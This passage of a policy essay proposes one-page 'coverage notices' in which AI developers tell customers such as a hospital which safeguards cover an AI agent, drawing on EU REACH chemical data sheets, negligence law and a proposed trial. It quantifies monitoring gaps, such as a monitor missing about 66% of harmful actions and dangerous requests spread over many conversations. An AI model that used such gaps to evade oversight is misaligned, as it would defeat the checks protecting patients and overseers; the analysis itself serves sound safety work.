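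| Remaining risks | The developer's monitor misses about 66% of harmful actions |
| | Drafts may omit or invent clinical facts; the developer has not measured how often this happens with Eastmoor's records |
| | Someone with a staff account could spread a dangerous request over many conversations |
| Events that void the notice | A new model version, tool, permission or cloud platform |
| | Any use outside the covered uses |
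| | Any listed safeguard stops for more than 24 hours |
| | Three months pass without renewal |

The 66% combines partial coverage with imperfect detection (1 − 0.4 × 0.85). It will probably surprise a manager who has heard only that the developer monitors the agent. Eastmoor's weekly review would not make up for this by itself. If one session in 50 had a particular fault, a sample of 50 would include at least one example about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But if the hospital ran 5,000 sessions a week, a single harmful session would have only a 1% chance of being in the sample. Read-only access protects better against rare events because it limits what the agent can do in sessions that nobody checks.

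The classifier entry covers only biological weapons, so Eastmoor would have to ask about chemical and nuclear ones. The monitoring entry doesn't reveal which sessions the monitor reads, so a dishonest employee would gain little from seeing the notice. Under the four-class scheme, the agent's own harmful actions would count as "partly controlled" unless the hospital could show that its additional safeguards were enough.

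When the notice becomes void, the hospital should stop using the agent until the developer issues a new notice. A sudden stop could delay care, so staff need a way to do the work manually. The developer should announce a new model version in advance and keep the old version running until the hospital has the new notice. The hospital has to report changes that only it can see, such as a department that starts using the agent for children.

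Developers could not write thousands of notices by hand, but they could generate much of each one from records of the customer's model, interface, tools and privacy settings. The European Commission's *CARACAL Paper on REACH Review Action 3* (2020) similarly encourages industry to use standard formats and software for chemical safety data sheets, partly so that the information suits its users better.

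### Notices that nobody reads

People ignore many warnings, and a busy hospital may file the notice unread. REACH inspections of 898 companies in 29 countries in 2017 provide some evidence on this. The companies were not a representative sample, and inspectors mostly checked whether information existed, not its quality. According to ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018), 24% of the 519 users inspected had not received a safety data sheet with exposure scenarios for the hazardous substance they used. Among the 328 users with a recorded answer, however, 75% had applied the conditions in the scenarios without changes.

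Customers were much worse at responding when a scenario did not fit their use. Of 258 companies that distributed chemicals or mixed them into products, 43% had identified a use that their own supplier had not covered, and 70% of those had not informed the supplier. About 3% of the end users inspected, or only about 11 companies, had a use outside the identified ones, and none had made its own assessment. The number is small, but it suggests that a duty to assess uncovered uses needs to be enforced.

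The documents may be part of the problem. ECHA found that 77% of suppliers sent every customer the same set of scenarios, and about a third of the sets contained more than ten. *Optimizing the benefit of REACH worker exposure assessments* (Otten, Marquart and colleagues, 2022) reports that people generally consider the scenarios too long and complex, and that end users hardly know them. The chemical industry paid for this study, and its 21 interviews centred on a few Dutch companies, but participants from other European countries recognised the same problems. End users also often buy mixtures, for which suppliers do not have to provide exposure scenarios, so even careful users may not know them.

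A one-page notice describing a customer's own setup should work better than 50 generic scenarios. The developer should still depend as little as possible on people reading it. Its software could block the connection of any tool outside the covered uses until the hospital had requested a new notice. It could also alert the hospital's named contact when the monitor stopped, so that nobody has to remember the 24-hour limit. Having staff tick a box to confirm they have read the notice would add almost nothing.

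### Notices that shift liability

A hospital's lawyer might see the notice as a way for the developer to avoid blame. If a clinician missed an invented allergy in a draft, the developer could say that the hospital was responsible for checking drafts. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation can reduce the liability of responsible developers, which would worry the lawyer. But they also want AI companies to remain responsible for harm further down the chain, even when someone else misuses the system. They cite the precedent of nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm by third parties if security was inadequate.

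This objection is stronger than the worry about reading, because the notice would create a record that the hospital knew about the risk. But withholding the information would not protect the hospital. Its patients would still suffer the harm, and the hospital could not add a safeguard or negotiate a lower price or better terms.

A fair notice should give the hospital only work that it can do better than the developer or that results from its own choices. Clinicians have to check clinical facts because the developer can't examine the patient. Eastmoor has to keep logs because it asked the developer not to. But if the developer could extend its monitor to every session for $20,000 a year, it should not ask the hospital to spend $200,000 on staff to read those sessions. ISO 14971 similarly puts safer design and protective measures ahead of information for users.

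American negligence law may also limit how much responsibility a developer can pass on. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care, even though most tugs had no such receiver, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a developer that left a cheap safeguard off might be liable even if its rivals did the same and the notice disclosed the gap. A hospital that ignored a cheap safeguard on its own list would have a similarly weak defense.

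The contract should hold the developer responsible for errors in its own entries, such as listing a classifier as running when the developer has switched it off. It should also let the hospital reject a duty it cannot perform. The developer would then have to add a safeguard or narrow the covered uses. A large hospital group could insist on such terms, but a small clinic probably could not. Trade associations could help by negotiating a standard notice for their members. Under REACH, they already collect members' typical conditions of use and pass them to suppliers.

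### A trial of coverage notices

Otten and colleagues found that little was known about how well safe-use information works even for chemicals, some 15 years after REACH came into force. A developer could test AI notices in a randomised trial of hospitals that use similar agents, sending the one-page notice to half of them and only the usual documentation to the rest. A third group could receive the same facts in a 40-page document, to test whether length matters. For ethical reasons, the developer should close any serious gap or disclose it to everyone before the trial, and send the notice to all the hospitals afterwards.

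The trial should mainly measure what hospitals do, because managers may say they have read a document and change nothing. After three months, assessors who did not know which hospitals had received the notice would check whether the required safeguards were working. With the hospitals' permission, they could put an obvious error in a draft for a fictitious patient and see whether a clinician caught it. They could also try to log in with the account of someone who had left the hospital, and check whether the hospital had reported any uses that were not covered. If 40% of hospitals normally had the safeguards in place, about 100 hospitals in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%.

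The trial should also measure whether disclosing gaps leads to more harmful attempts. Assessors could compare the number of attempts at disclosed gaps with the number at similar undisclosed ones. They would need the hospitals' own logs, because a developer cannot count attempts in places it doesn't monitor. Suppose the notice raised the share of protected hospitals from 40% to 60%, and the added safeguards stopped 80% of attempts. The share of attempts that succeed would fall from 68% to 52%, so attempts could rise by about 31% before more of them succeeded than without the notice.
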